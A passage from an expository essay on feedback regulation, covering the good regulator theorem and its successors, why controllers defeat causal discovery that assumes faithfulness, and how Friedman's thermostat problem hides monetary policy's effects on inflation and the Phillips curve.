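A stored −8 in the bath, or a certain amount of methylation in the cell, corresponds to something outside. People have long disputed whether it counts as a model. Conant and Ashby claimed that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. They concluded that designers of regulators must make models, and that a brain that keeps its owner alive must build models of its surroundings.

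"Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" proves a more modest claim than its title suggests. Among regulators that make the entropy of the outcome as low as possible, the simplest always takes the same action when the system is in the same state.

The proof rests on the fact that entropy falls when probability shifts from a less likely outcome to a more likely one. In the table game, suppose that a player who sees the row makes the winning reply to rows 2 and 3, but in row 1 tosses a coin between β, which gives *a*, and α, which gives *b*. If the rows are equally likely, the outcome is *a* five times in six and *b* once in six, with an entropy of 0.65 bits. If the player always chooses β in row 1, the outcome is always *a* and the entropy is zero. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state. It may still mix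 actions that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby count this as unnecessary complexity, and removing it leaves one action for each state.

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth calls the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematical paper. The proof assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, so a regulator that merely copies the state as its action counts as a model. Alfred Harwood adds in *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* that in some systems the best regulator takes the same action in every state. Its action then reveals nothing about the system. Harwood fairly concludes that the theorem is a neat result about random variables and entropy which, by itself, doesn't tell us much about models.

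Harwood's follow-up, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, drops the assumption of perfect knowledge, so the regulator's observation may leave it uncertain about the system's state. Harwood proves that, of the regulators that achieve the lowest outcome entropy, the simplest takes the same action after any two observations that leave the same probabilities for the system's states. It therefore behaves as if it acted on those probabilities alone. As with the original theorem, it need not calculate them, and a printed table listing the right action for each observation would work as well.

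### Whether the theorem covers a thermostat

Kennaway objects that these theorems don't apply to control systems at all, arguing in the discussion under Harwood's generalization that a room thermostat keeps a room at the chosen temperature "without modelling or learning anything". Conant and Ashby's regulator responds to the state of the system, whereas a thermostat senses the outcome. In the comments on *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, Kennaway also describes a precision temperature controller that senses only the temperature and tunes its own settings. Its manual shows no sign of a model.

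Other commenters replied that a feedback loop can be unrolled in time, so that the outcome at one step affects the action at the next and no variable affects itself. Kennaway rejected this because real thermostats work in continuous time. The halving controller works in steps, so unrolling describes it exactly, but the theorem still does not fit. Its first action is zero whatever the disturbance, which a regulator that saw the state would never do. Harwood's version fits the second step better, because the first error of 8 °C is an observation that reveals the disturbance. A regulator with the lowest possible entropy would then cancel the whole disturbance at once. The halving controller takes several more steps, so it isn't a "good regulator" by this definition, although it ends up exactly on target.

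Thermostats control temperature without predicting anything, as Kennaway says. But an integrating thermostat stores a number that matches the disturbance, and the dispute is partly about whether such a number counts as a model.

### When a memory has to be a model

Wentworth's repair of the theorem specifies when a regulator's memory must contain a model in a stronger sense. The regulator first receives some data and stores part of it. It acts only after receiving more information, which determines its task. It must act optimally while storing as little as possible. The tasks must also be varied enough that any two different sets of probabilities for the system's state require different actions in at least one task. Under these conditions, the memory must contain exactly the probabilities that the early data give for the system's state, because the regulator needs all of them to act optimally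 in every task and needs nothing else from those data.

The bath example shows why the variety of tasks matters. Suppose the first data show either that the disturbance is certain to be 8 °C or that it is equally likely to be 4 or 12 °C. A controller that only has to minimise the average squared error should choose −8 in both cases, so its memory doesn't need to distinguish them. If the later task might be to predict whether the disturbance exceeds 10 °C, its memory must distinguish them. A thermostat has only one task and needs to store only a single number, so Wentworth's theorem gives no reason to expect a full model inside it. The theorem gives a better reason to expect one in a regulator that must handle many different tasks, but only if the regulator performs optimally and has to economise on storage.

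In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Giulio Ruffini defines a model by description length. A regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator's program makes the shortest description of the world shorter. Ruffini measures success by Δ, the number of bits by which the regulator shortens the description of the system's output. He derives an upper limit on the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator, given the output. That limit halves for each bit by which the pair's shared information falls short of Δ.

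This resembles Ashby's blocked channel. In Ruffini's set-up the output is also the regulator's only input, so an extremely simple output gives the regulator very little information. Its program must therefore contain from the start whatever it needs to cancel a complicated disturbance. But the definition doesn't suit the halving controller well. Without control, the outcome is 8 at every step, which is at least as easy to describe as 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on. Δ is therefore not positive, and the controller doesn't count as a good regulator, even though it removes the whole error. Ruffini recommends choosing an output that isn't already simple without the regulator, which rules out a constant disturbance.

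### Beliefs that an observer can assign

In more recent work, Baltieri and colleagues show that, under the assumptions of the internal model principle, an observer can consistently describe a controller as holding beliefs about its surroundings. Each state of the controller's memory corresponds to a set of possible states of the world. These beliefs are very limited, because while the controller is on target they change by themselves and incoming observations have no effect on them.

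*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) removes most of the assumptions. It starts from a set of acceptable combinations of regulator state and world state. A regulator is good if this set contains a group of combinations that the system never leaves once it is there. An observer can then interpret each regulator state in the group as a "belief" that the world is in one of the states paired with that regulator state. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently with what the regulator senses, although they may discard some of the information. Every regulator that is good in this sense therefore has a model, in that an observer can interpret it as having one.

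To test this on the halving controller, suppose that an error of up to half a degree is acceptable. The error halves at each step, so once it is within half a degree it stays there. A suitable group therefore contains every pair of disturbance and stored action that leaves an error in that range. A stored action of −8 corresponds to the belief that the disturbance is between 7.5 and 8.5 °C. If the sensor now reads 0.3 °C, the stored action changes to −8.15 and the range becomes 7.65 to 8.65 °C. Both ranges contain the true disturbance, 8.3 °C. The reading and the old stored action together identify the disturbance exactly, but the new stored action only places it within a one-degree range.

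Erasing the memory makes the beliefs false. If the disturbance is 8 °C and the stored action is zero, the corresponding belief is that the disturbance lies within half a degree of zero. The next three beliefs, centred on 4, 6 and 7 °C, are also false. At the fourth step the range is 7 to 8 °C, which includes the true value again. The theorem doesn't cover this recovery, because it applies only to combinations that were acceptable to begin with.

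Virgo and colleagues stress that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the regulator, and that another observer could choose different ones. They accept that some models are trivial. A doorstop holds a door open but has no internal states to change, yet an observer can still assign it, under the theorem, the permanent belief that the door is in a position where it will stay open. For this reason they don't conclude, as Conant and Ashby did, that designers must begin by building a model. Their proof covers only deterministic systems that change in steps, and they say that extending it to random disturbances is not straightforward.

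## Why causal discovery from data goes wrong under regulation

Researchers who cannot run experiments often use algorithms that infer causes from patterns of dependence in data. In Kennaway's first simulation, the only strong correlation such an algorithm would find is between the disturbance and the action, which have no direct causal link. Whether an algorithm can recover the real links from such data depends on what it assumes about how causal links produce correlations.

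### Causal graphs, the Markov condition and faithfulness

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Most discovery methods allow no cycles, so following the arrows from a variable never leads back to it.

Under the Markov condition, a variable is independent of everything except its own effects, given its direct causes. The condition requires the causal graph to include every common cause of its variables. If a draught cools a bath and cold water sets off an alarm, then once we know the water temperature, knowing about the draught doesn't help predict the alarm. Learning about a common effect, however, can make unrelated causes dependent. Draughts and cold flasks placed in the bath may be unrelated, but if the water is cold and nobody put a flask in, a draught becomes more likely.

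The Markov condition specifies when variables must be independent, but it never requires dependence. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables requires no independence, so it is compatible with any data. Discovery algorithms therefore add a second assumption, faithfulness, under which variables are independent only where the Markov condition requires it. *When causation does not imply correlation* summarizes faithfulness as "no causation without correlation".

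### The PC algorithm on a working controller

Constraint-based algorithms build a graph from a series of independence tests. A standard example is the PC algorithm, which Zhang and Spirtes (2008) explain in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*. It starts with a link between every pair of variables, then deletes the link between any two that are independent, either outright or once some other variables are known. Next, it looks for three variables in a row whose ends are not linked. If it found the ends independent without taking the middle variable into account, it draws an arrow from each end to the middle variable, making it their common effect.

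Kennaway's controller contains a cycle, because the action affects the outcome and the outcome affects the action. Strictly, this puts it outside the algorithm's scope, but someone who had only the data would not know that. With three variables and a significance threshold of 0.05, the tests go as follows:

| Test | Correlation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance and outcome | 0.043 | delete the link |
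| Action and outcome | 0.002 | delete the link |
| Disturbance and action | −0.999 | keep the link |

The algorithm then stops, because it conditions only on variables still linked to the pair, and the outcome has no links left. The finished graph contains neither of the real links. It joins the disturbance to the action with an undirected link and leaves the outcome isolated.

Testing whether the outcome is independent of the disturbance at a given level of the action would expose the mistake. If the outcome were isolated, the two would be independent. But Y = D + A, so at any given level of the action, the outcome rises and falls exactly with the disturbance. Their partial correlation, which is the correlation left after removing what the action predicts about each, is 1. Faller and Janzing (2025), in *On Different Notions of Redundancy in Conditional-Independence-Based Discovery of Graphical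 Models*, recommend checking a finished graph with tests that weren't used to build it. They warn that some of these tests add no evidence, because the laws of probability already determine their results.

The extra test works less well when part of the disturbance is unmeasured. In Kennaway's third simulation, the observer can measure 90 per cent of the disturbance's variance. The reported correlations imply a partial correlation of only 0.14 between the outcome and the measured part, given the action. Doubling the controller's gain would roughly halve this correlation, and doubling the gain again would bring the correlation below the threshold.

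A longer record makes matters worse. In a run four times as long, the small correlation between disturbance and outcome would probably become significant. The algorithm would then keep that link as well as the one between disturbance and action. The action and the outcome would still be uncorrelated, so the algorithm would make the disturbance their common effect:

action → disturbance ← outcome.

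Both arrows into the disturbance are wrong, since nothing in the system affects it. Yet this graph passes every independence test on the three variables. Drawing the action A and the outcome Y independently, then calculating the disturbance as D = Y − A, would produce data with the same distribution.

### How unlikely is an exact balance?

The usual defence of faithfulness is that effects are unlikely to cancel exactly. Suppose exercise burns calories but also makes a person hungrier. Let α be the direct effect of exercise on the person's calorie balance, β its effect on hunger and γ the effect of hunger on the balance. The total effect is α + βγ, which is zero only if α = −βγ. If the three numbers are treated as coordinates in space, the points where the effects cancel form a surface, which has no volume. *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, generalises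 this to linear systems. The parameter values that break faithfulness have measure zero, so a smooth probability distribution over the parameters gives them zero probability.

Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, replies that the parameters of natural systems do not come from a smooth distribution. Rational numbers also have measure zero among the real numbers, yet people encounter them all the time because they do not pick numbers at random from the real line. Organisms whose internal mechanisms balance well are more likely to survive, so evolution makes balanced parameters common. Biologists also choose to study such systems because they stay stable.

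Andersen's main example is a group of sea slugs that live in estuaries, where salinity changes with the tides. Andersen argues that two ion pumps in their muscle cells work together to make internal salinity independent of external salinity over a wide range. The evidence for full independence is weak, because the biological study Andersen quotes reports that the concentrations of both sodium and potassium in the cells fall in fresher water and rise in saltier water.

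The general reply is still sound, because the measure-zero argument depends on an assumption about how parameters arise. But selection for steadiness need not produce zero correlation. The heater with a noisy sensor kept the bath steadiest at a gain that left the outcome correlated with the disturbance. Andersen partly allows for this by pointing out that a near-balance causes the same trouble as an exact one when measurement is too imprecise to distinguish the two.

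In the integrating controller, the action and the outcome are uncorrelated in the long run at every gain that keeps the loop stable. Faithfulness fails across this whole range, so the argument that violations occur only on a set of parameters with measure zero does not apply.

### Averaging can also hide dependence

*When Dependence Disappears*, a 2026 paper on nonlinear systems, describes how dependence can disappear without a regulator. The effect of one variable on another may change sign as the system moves between states, so the positive and negative effects largely cancel in the pooled data. The paper illustrates this with predators and prey in alternating phases of collapse and recovery. A simpler example is opening a window, which cools a house in winter and warms it in a heatwave. Over a record with equal numbers of cold and hot days, window opening and temperature change could be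 almost uncorrelated.

The paper argues that this needs no fine-tuning, since ordinary oscillations can produce it. But the balance still has to be fairly close. If the effect is equally strong in both seasons and 60 per cent of the days are cold, the correlation can reach a magnitude of 0.2, which is large enough to detect with about 100 independent observations.

When averaging hides the correlation, the outcome still varies. The windows change the temperature, and sorting the days by season reveals the dependence. A regulator prevents the change itself. If it works in all seasons, the temperature stays steady even when the record is sorted by season, and the disturbance shows up in the regulator's action. The random player and the winning player in Ashby's table game differed in the same way.

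### Failures that tests can detect

Zhang and Spirtes ask whether the data alone can show that faithfulness has failed. They call a failure detectable if the pattern of independences is not faithful to any graph without cycles. If the pattern is faithful to a wrong graph, no independence test can reveal the failure.

One of their detectable cases has two fair coins and a bell. The bell rings with probability 0.2 if the coins match and 0.8 if they differ. It rings half the time whichever way the first coin lands, so it is independent of that coin even though the coin affects it. The same holds for the second coin. But once the second coin's result is known, the first coin determines whether the probability is 0.2 or 0.8. No graph without cycles is faithful to this combination of independence and dependence.

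Kennaway's short record looks similar because the outcome seems unrelated to the disturbance and to the action separately, but depends on each once the other is known. The two correlations cannot both be exactly zero, though, because an outcome that varies in the additive system must correlate with the disturbance, the action or both. The leftover test fails because one of the two variables that seem unrelated to the outcome is in fact weakly related to it.

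Zhang and Spirtes also suggest a more cautious version of the PC algorithm. For three variables linked in a row, it checks every set that separates the ends. If the middle variable belongs to some of these sets but not to others, the algorithm leaves the directions of the arrows undecided. In simulations by Ramsey and colleagues, this version was more reliable than the original even when faithfulness held, because it also avoided conclusions that the sample was too small to support. It would not help with Kennaway's controller, because the short record leaves no three variables linked in a row, and in the long record the wrong arrows pass the check.

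Zhang and Spirtes's main theorem is that an undetectable failure requires a triangle, meaning three variables with a direct link between every pair. It assumes the Markov condition and a graph with no unnecessary arrows. Andersen notes that the two pumps in the sea slug example do not form a triangle. Under the theorem, this makes the failure detectable, provided that researchers measure the pumps as well as the salinities. Andersen instead treats the missing triangle as putting the pumps beyond Zhang and Spirtes's methods, so the theorem weakens Andersen's point.

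Zhang and Spirtes also class thermostats as detectable. Turning on a furnace changes the room's temperature for a while but has no effect on it in the long run, although a chain of causes connects the furnace to the later temperature. However, the theorem does not cover graphs with cycles. The disturbance, outcome and action in Kennaway's first simulation do not form a triangle, yet their long-run correlations are faithful to a wrong graph. So Kennaway is right that such failures are undetectable in this case, if the data are simultaneous readings of the three variables and the record is long enough.

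### The Watt governor

Kennaway concludes in the paper's abstract that no method requiring faithfulness applies to control systems. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, agrees that regulation often breaks faithfulness but argues that this does little harm. Weinberger's main example is the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine's speed nearly constant as its load changes.

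The engine turns a spindle that carries heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the throttle. Less steam then reaches the engine, so it slows down. In control terms, the load is the disturbance, the speed is the outcome and the steam supply is the action.

Suppose the load rises briefly at step 0 and the engine is back at its old speed by step 100. A chain of causes leads from the load at step 0 to the speed at step 100, but the two are uncorrelated. Weinberger calls this a failure of transitivity, because each cause in the chain affects the next but the first has no effect on the last. In the exercise example, by contrast, two lasting effects happen to be equal and opposite.

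The contrast is slightly less sharp than Weinberger suggests, because the governor also has opposing effects. The engine's inertia preserves a change in speed while the throttle counteracts it. But these effects need not match in size. A controller that removes half of the remaining error at each step and one that removes a third both leave almost no error after 100 steps. Weinberger is therefore right that the measure-zero argument does not apply here.

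A lasting change in the load does affect the speed. When the arms are at rest, the forces on the balls balance, which gives

ω = (1/n) √(g / (l cos θ)),

where ω is the engine's speed, n the gearing between engine and spindle, g gravity, l the length of the arms and θ their angle from the vertical. A lighter load needs less steam, so the arms must settle at a wider angle, and this requires a higher speed. If they settle at 45° instead of 40°, the engine runs about 4 per cent faster. Like the heater that acts in proportion to its error, the governor corrects a lasting disturbance only in part.

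The direction of causation between speed and angle also depends on the time scale. In the short run, the speed determines the angle of the arms. Once everything has settled, the load determines how much steam the engine needs, the steam needed determines the angle that supplies it, and the angle determines the speed. Weinberger argues that both descriptions are correct, the first while the system is still changing and the second after it has settled.

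The same approach works for Kennaway's controller. When the action stops changing, the outcome equals the target and the action equals the target minus the disturbance. With a fixed target, the graph of the settled system has one arrow, from disturbance to action, and none to or from the outcome. The PC algorithm found this link and no others in the short record. The graph correctly predicts that moving the bath to a colder room will permanently raise the heater's output and leave the water temperature unchanged.

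The same graph fails when someone interferes with the controller. It has no link between action and outcome, so it predicts that holding the heater's output constant would not affect the water, but every disturbance would then reach the water unopposed. The graph also does not show that a controller exists.

Weinberger's condition is hard to meet without knowing how fast the system settles. The longer record from Kennaway's simulation mixes the two time scales. Its strong correlation describes the settled system, while the weak one comes from the loop's slight delay, and together they make the algorithm draw the wrong arrows. Sampling before the loop settles doesn't necessarily help. When Kennaway made the disturbances ten times faster than the controller, the action was uncorrelated with every other variable.

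Kennaway's conclusion is also too broad. An algorithm that assumes faithfulness can find the right graph for lasting changes. With closely spaced readings, it could also find part of the mechanism if the variables included the action's rate of change, which is an exact multiple of the error. Some methods rule this out. Kennaway points out that Lacerda and colleagues' method for systems with loops excludes variables that add up others over time, and that they recommend sampling at a rate too slow to catch the temporary changes.

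### Perfect adaptation in a bathtub

*Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (Blom and Mooij, 2021) studies perfect adaptation, in which a variable responds to a lasting change and then returns exactly to its old value, as the tumbling rate of *E. coli* does. Blom and Mooij find the causal graph of a settled system by causal ordering, a method from the economist Herbert Simon that works out the order in which the system's equations can be solved.

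One of their examples is a bathtub with a running tap and an open drain. The water level changes with the difference between inflow and outflow, the pressure follows the level, and the outflow follows the pressure multiplied by the size of the drain. Once nothing is changing, the order of solution is:

1. The tap fixes the inflow.
2. The level is steady only if outflow equals inflow, so the equation for the level determines the outflow.
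3. With the outflow and the drain size known, the equation for the outflow determines the pressure.
4. The equation for the pressure determines the level.

Causes in the settled tub therefore run from inflow to outflow to pressure to level. While the water is still rising or falling, the level affects the pressure and the pressure affects the outflow, which is the reverse order. The drain first enters at step 3, so it can have no lasting effect on the outflow. With the values from Blom and Mooij's simulation, the settled tub looks like this:

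| Drain size | Inflow | Outflow | Pressure | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 | 5 | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |

A smaller drain lets less water out at first, but the water rises until the extra pressure restores the outflow. When Denver Dash ran the PC algorithm on simulated data from a settled tub, the algorithm returned the graph of the settled system.

Blom and Mooij also give a test for perfect adaptation that needs only settled data, before and after an experiment. The experimenter must know which variable's equation the experiment changes. The system is capable of perfect adaptation if either of two things happens:

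- That variable settles at its old value.
- The experiment changes another variable that is not downstream of it in the graph learned from the settled data.

Changing the drain meets the first condition, because it changes the equation for the outflow but not the settled outflow. Their model of a viral infection meets the second. Changing how strongly infected cells activate the immune response changes the settled number of infected cells, even though no path in the graph leads from the immune response to those cells.

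Learning the graph for this test still requires faithfulness, but to the independences of the settled system rather than to its mechanism, which is a further exception to Kennaway's general conclusion. The test can miss some adapting systems. The paper's basic enzyme reaction, for example, adapts perfectly, but the method detects this only after someone rewrites the reaction's equations.

### The protein-signalling data

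Blom and Mooij then model a chain of proteins that passes signals through a cell. RAS activates RAF, which activates MEK, which activates ERK. In their model, ERK also suppresses RAS. They assume that the reactions that activate and deactivate ERK are saturated, so the rate at which active ERK changes depends on MEK and not on ERK itself. Deviations in MEK then accumulate in the level of active ERK, as errors accumulate in the stored sum of an integrating controller.

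In the simulations, a stronger outside signal raised RAS, RAF and MEK until ERK had risen enough to bring them back to their old levels. Only ERK changed permanently. A drug that weakens MEK's effect on ERK led to more active MEK, because active ERK holds steady only if MEK's total effect on it stays the same. With the simulation's values, reducing MEK's activity from 1.1 to 1.0 raises the settled amount of active MEK from 0.76 to 0.84.

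Blom and Mooij ran the settled model 500 times with different strengths of the drug and applied a simple discovery algorithm, which concludes that one variable causes another if the experimental setting affects the first and doesn't improve predictions of the second once the first is known. The algorithm inferred that MEK causes RAF, but not the reverse. The result is partly right, because MEK does influence RAF through ERK and RAS, but it misses RAF's direct activation of MEK. Anyone who read it as a map of the chain would have the order of RAF and MEK backwards.

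Such reversals have also appeared in analyses of real protein data. Blom and Mooij suggest perfect adaptation as one possible explanation; measurement error is another. They compared their model, and the simple chain from RAF to MEK to ERK that Sachs and colleagues had proposed, with single-cell measurements by Sachs and colleagues from 2005. Researchers often use these measurements to test discovery algorithms.

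| Observation in the cells | Simple chain predicts it | Adaptive model predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| RAF and MEK vary together | yes | yes |
| MEK and ERK do not vary together | no | no |
| The MEK inhibitor changes RAF | no | yes |
| The MEK inhibitor changes MEK | no | yes |
| The MEK inhibitor changes ERK | yes | yes |

The adaptive model accounts for four of the five observations and the simple chain for two. The inhibitor raised active RAF and MEK, as the adaptive model predicts. But neither model explains why MEK and ERK show no detectable dependence (p = 0.35), even though MEK directly activates ERK. Other experiments have found strong correlations between the two, so Blom and Mooij suggest that the measurements may have been taken too late to catch ERK's response.

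The discovery algorithm found none of the causal patterns it looks for in the real data at a significance level of 0.01. It could infer that MEK causes RAF only if the inhibitor and RAF were independent given MEK, and they were not (p = 3 × 10⁻⁸). This dependence was much weaker than the one between the inhibitor and MEK given RAF (p = 8 × 10⁻¹⁶⁸). Imperfect adaptation could produce this difference, but Blom and Mooij say that, strictly, nothing can be concluded from it. They do not present their model as realistic, and they note that a model with so many parameters can easily fit a few observations. Another substance in the same experiments strongly reduced MEK while leaving RAF and ERK nearly unchanged, which neither model explains well. Blom and Mooij doubt that these data are rich enough to determine how the proteins affect one another.

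## Central banks and the missing correlation between policy and inflation

Unlike cell biologists, who can add an inhibitor and measure again, economists who study monetary policy mostly have to work from the record of what a central bank did and what happened to prices. The bank was usually trying to keep inflation steady, and if it succeeded, its policy may appear to have had no effect on inflation. Economists call this problem Friedman's thermostat, after Milton Friedman, who argued for decades that growth in the quantity of money drives inflation.

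### Friedman's thermostat

In *The Fed's Thermostat* (2003), a Wall Street Journal article, Friedman compared US inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat in a very variable climate. From about 1985, inflation looked as if the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had acquired a fairly good thermostat and set it to a slowly falling target.

Friedman's explanation uses the quantity equation, which says that the quantity of money times its velocity (how often people spend it) equals the price level times output. In growth rates, this is approximately

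inflation = money growth + velocity growth − output growth.

The equation has the same form as Y = D + A, with money growth as the action and the other two terms as the disturbance. Velocity rose to nearly 20 per cent above its trend by 1997, then fell back to trend by mid-2003. The Federal Reserve kept money growth down to 3.2 per cent a year during the rise and let it reach 7.5 per cent during the fall. Inflation stayed low in both periods, so anyone looking only at money growth and inflation would have seen little connection between them.

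Friedman doesn't draw that lesson about correlations in his article, but other economists had done so long before. Nelson (2007), in *Milton Friedman and U.S. Monetary History*, traces it to the British economist Alan Walters, who wrote in 1966 that if a monetary authority stabilised income growth perfectly, money growth would vary while income growth stayed constant. Levis Kochin, a student of Friedman's, worked on the idea in the 1970s. Friedman showed little interest at first, then accepted the logic in 1984 but pointed out that, in the data, output varied more when money growth did. In 1967 he had described policymakers as "vainly trying to lean against next year's wind" while creating that wind themselves.

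By 2000 Friedman had changed his mind, because money growth had varied a good deal since 1992 while output had stayed fairly steady. He still used the thermostat to explain only part of the loose relationship between money and income in quarterly figures. In 2006 he instead stressed that money growth had become much steadier over the decades, and he credited this for the steadier output. That is hard to explain with a thermostat alone, because a bank that starts to offset disturbances it used to ignore has to vary its action more. If action and outcome both become steadier, either the disturbances have shrunk or, as Friedman believed, the bank used to cause some of them.

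### The driver and the hills

The Canadian economist Nick Rowe, whose work with Yetman applied the same reasoning to policymakers' errors, retold the problem as a story about a car, which the political scientist Henry Farrell quotes at length in Washington Monthly. A passenger who knows nothing about cars watches a skilled driver keep a constant speed on a hilly road. The passenger sees the pedal move and the slope change while the speed stays the same, and concludes that neither affects the speed.

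Recording the slope as well and estimating both effects together in a regression does not reveal the pedal's effect if the driver keeps the speed perfectly constant. Suppose each centimetre of pedal adds 10 km/h and each percentage point of slope takes off 5 km/h. A perfect driver then presses half a centimetre further for every point of slope. Because the pedal always moves in step with the slope, effects of 10 and −5 fit the record exactly, but so do effects of zero and zero, or −10 and 5, and no regression can show which pair is correct.

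A less skilled driver breaks this perfect match, but Rowe argues that the passenger would then only be measuring the driver's forecast errors. How misleading that is depends on why the pedal moves when the slope doesn't. Let e be the part of the pedal's movement that the slope does not predict, and W the effect of everything else on the speed, such as wind. If W is unrelated to the slope, the regression's estimate of the pedal's effect is

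10 + cov(e, W) / var(e).

The results for several drivers are:

| Why the pedal moves on a constant slope | Estimated effect of 1 cm of pedal, in km/h |
|---|---|
| The driver's foot twitches at random | 10 |
| The driver feels the wind and offsets twice its effect | 5 |
| The driver feels the wind and offsets all of it | 0 |
| The driver feels the wind and offsets half of it | −10 |

Rowe's claim is therefore slightly too strong. A passenger who had measured the slope correctly could learn the pedal's true effect from the driver's purely random mistakes. But the passenger can't tell random mistakes from responses to something unrecorded. Recording the wind would help only until the driver responded to something else the passenger had missed.

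Economists face this problem when they predict a central bank's interest rate from published data and treat the unexplained part as an accidental change in policy. Some of it may be accidental, but the rest may be the bank's response to information the economists left out, which biases the estimate. The unexplained part of the outcome does not help either, because the error that remains under the best regulator is uncorrelated with anything the regulator observed.

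The estimate of −10 is an example of what Rowe calls a correlation with the "wrong" sign. A driver who underestimates hills presses the pedal on the way up, but not far enough, so the car slows even as the driver gives it more gas. Farrell applies this to election campaigns, where a tactic that often precedes defeat may look incompetent even if it was the best response to a bad situation.

### Does the argument assume what it needs to show?

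The physicist and economics blogger Jason Smith objects that the thermostat argument protects a belief from evidence. In *Let's not assume that* (2018), he points out that a central bank with no influence on the economy would produce the same lack of correlation as one with perfect control. He recommends assuming that policy has no effect and waiting for the data to prove otherwise. In the comments, he adds that somebody must have known what the pedal does before the driver could use it well.

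Smith is right that a missing correlation is not evidence of control, and Friedman's figures show why. Economists calculate velocity by dividing total spending by the quantity of money. If spending had grown steadily for reasons unrelated to money, faster money growth would have appeared as falling velocity. The offset that Friedman admired would therefore look the same whether or not money affected spending. To rule this out, he would have needed to predict velocity without using spending data. Nelson reports that the interest forgone by holding money accounted for much of velocity's earlier behaviour, but Friedman called its behaviour in the 1990s atypical.

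Smith's recommendation has the same weakness as the belief he criticises. He says researchers who wrongly assumed policy had no effect would at least discover their mistake. If the central bank controls inflation well, they might not, because the correlation between policy and inflation would stay near zero however long they waited.

If the pedal did nothing, the car's speed would change on a hilly road. A steady speed there therefore shows that something is offsetting the hills, provided there is independent evidence that hills slow cars down. Further evidence is needed to show that the pedal is responsible.

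Rowe suggests watching a hill so steep that the car slows even with the pedal on the floor. In the example, the driver holds speed steady on gentler slopes by adding half a centimetre of pedal for each point of slope. Once the pedal reaches the floor, each further point slows the car by 5 km/h. Dividing 5 by one half gives the pedal's true effect, 10 km/h per centimetre. If the pedal had no effect, the car would have slowed on the gentler slopes too. The calculation assumes that each point of slope has the same effect on steep hills as on gentle ones, and that nothing else stops working when the pedal reaches the floor.

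*Economic analogies furiously sleep in the collective unconscious* (2012) quotes Rowe's explanation that the steep hill stands for the zero lower bound, the difficulty of cutting interest rates much below zero. Real cases are less clear than the car analogy because central banks at the bound have also used a second tool, buying bonds on a large scale.

Another approach is to look for a policy change that was not a response to inflation. Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read* quotes Rowe comparing this to turning a car's steering wheel at random in an open field. His example is Sweden, whose central bank raised interest rates because it feared low rates would cause financial instability. Inflation then fell, and the bank had to cut rates below their earlier level. This supports the usual view that higher rates reduce inflation, but it is only one episode, and inflation was also falling in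 the euro area around that time.

The period before effective control gives weaker evidence. Nelson calculates that from 1960 to 1979, growth in M1, a narrow measure of money, had a correlation of 0.52 with growth in nominal national income two quarters later. This could happen if money affected income and policymakers controlled it poorly. But banks also create money when they lend more in a boom, so part of the correlation may run from income to money. Nelson also notes that the correlation could have weakened later because the link itself was changing, rather than because policymakers were making good use of a stable one, and comparing the two periods can't rule that out.

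### How good policy can flatten the Phillips curve

The Phillips curve relates inflation to slack, the unused capacity in the economy. Economists often measure slack by how far unemployment is above its normal level. When unemployment is high, workers have less power to raise wages and firms have less reason to raise prices, so inflation should fall. A central bank relies on this relation when it raises interest rates to reduce spending.

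The relation between unemployment and inflation seemed to fade as inflation became steadier. In a draft of *The Slope of the Phillips Curve*, Hazell, Herreño and colleagues (2021) cite estimates by Stock and Watson. From 1960 to 1983, one extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with a 0.67-point fall in inflation over a year. From 2000 to early 2019, the fall was only 0.03 points. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment rose almost as high as in the early 1980s, but inflation fell much less.

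McLeay and Tenreyro showed in 2019 that good policy could hide the curve even if the true relation never changed. A one-period version of their argument is enough to see why. Let Y be inflation's distance from its target, A the extra unemployment that the bank brings about, and D a supply shock, such as a rise in oil prices:

Y = D − κA.

Here κ is the true slope. The bank dislikes both inflation and unemployment that are off target, so it minimises Y² + λA², where λ is the weight it gives to unemployment. Its best choice, and the inflation that results, are

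A = κD / (κ² + λ),  Y = λD / (κ² + λ).

Dividing the second by the first gives Y = (λ/κ)A, so inflation and unemployment rise together, the opposite of the Phillips curve. Suppose κ = 0.5 and λ = 0.25. A shock that would add one point to inflation leads the bank to accept one point of extra unemployment, and inflation rises by half a point. The slope in the data is +0.5, although the true slope is −0.5. The bank offsets half the shock, like the driver who offsets half the wind, but it does so deliberately. If it cared only about inflation, λ would be zero, inflation would never move, and the curve would look flat.

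Changes in demand, such as a fall in consumer spending, would reveal the true slope because they change unemployment without shifting the curve. But they push inflation and unemployment in opposite directions, so the bank can correct both at once and has every reason to cancel them. Only the demand shocks that it misjudges remain in the data. With the same values of κ and λ, the estimated slope depends on how large these are:

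| Variance of remaining demand shocks, relative to supply shocks | Estimated slope |
|---|---|
| 9 | −0.40 |
| 3 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 0 | +0.50 |

As the bank gets better at handling demand, the estimated curve flattens and then reverses, while the true slope stays at −0.5.

### What US states reveal

A central bank sets one interest rate for the whole country, so it can't offset a slump in Texas without affecting California. Several groups, including McLeay and Tenreyro, have therefore estimated the Phillips curve by comparing regions.

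Hazell and colleagues built price indexes for US states going back to 1978, concentrating on goods and services that people buy locally, because a firm that sets one price nationwide won't respond to unemployment in a single state. Their main regressions adjust for permanent differences between states and for anything that affects every state equally in a given quarter. The second adjustment, called time effects, removes the influence of national monetary policy, national supply shocks and changes in long-run inflation expectations. This leaves differences between states, such as the one between Texas in the mid-1980s, when falling oil prices caused a recession there, and states where unemployment was still falling.

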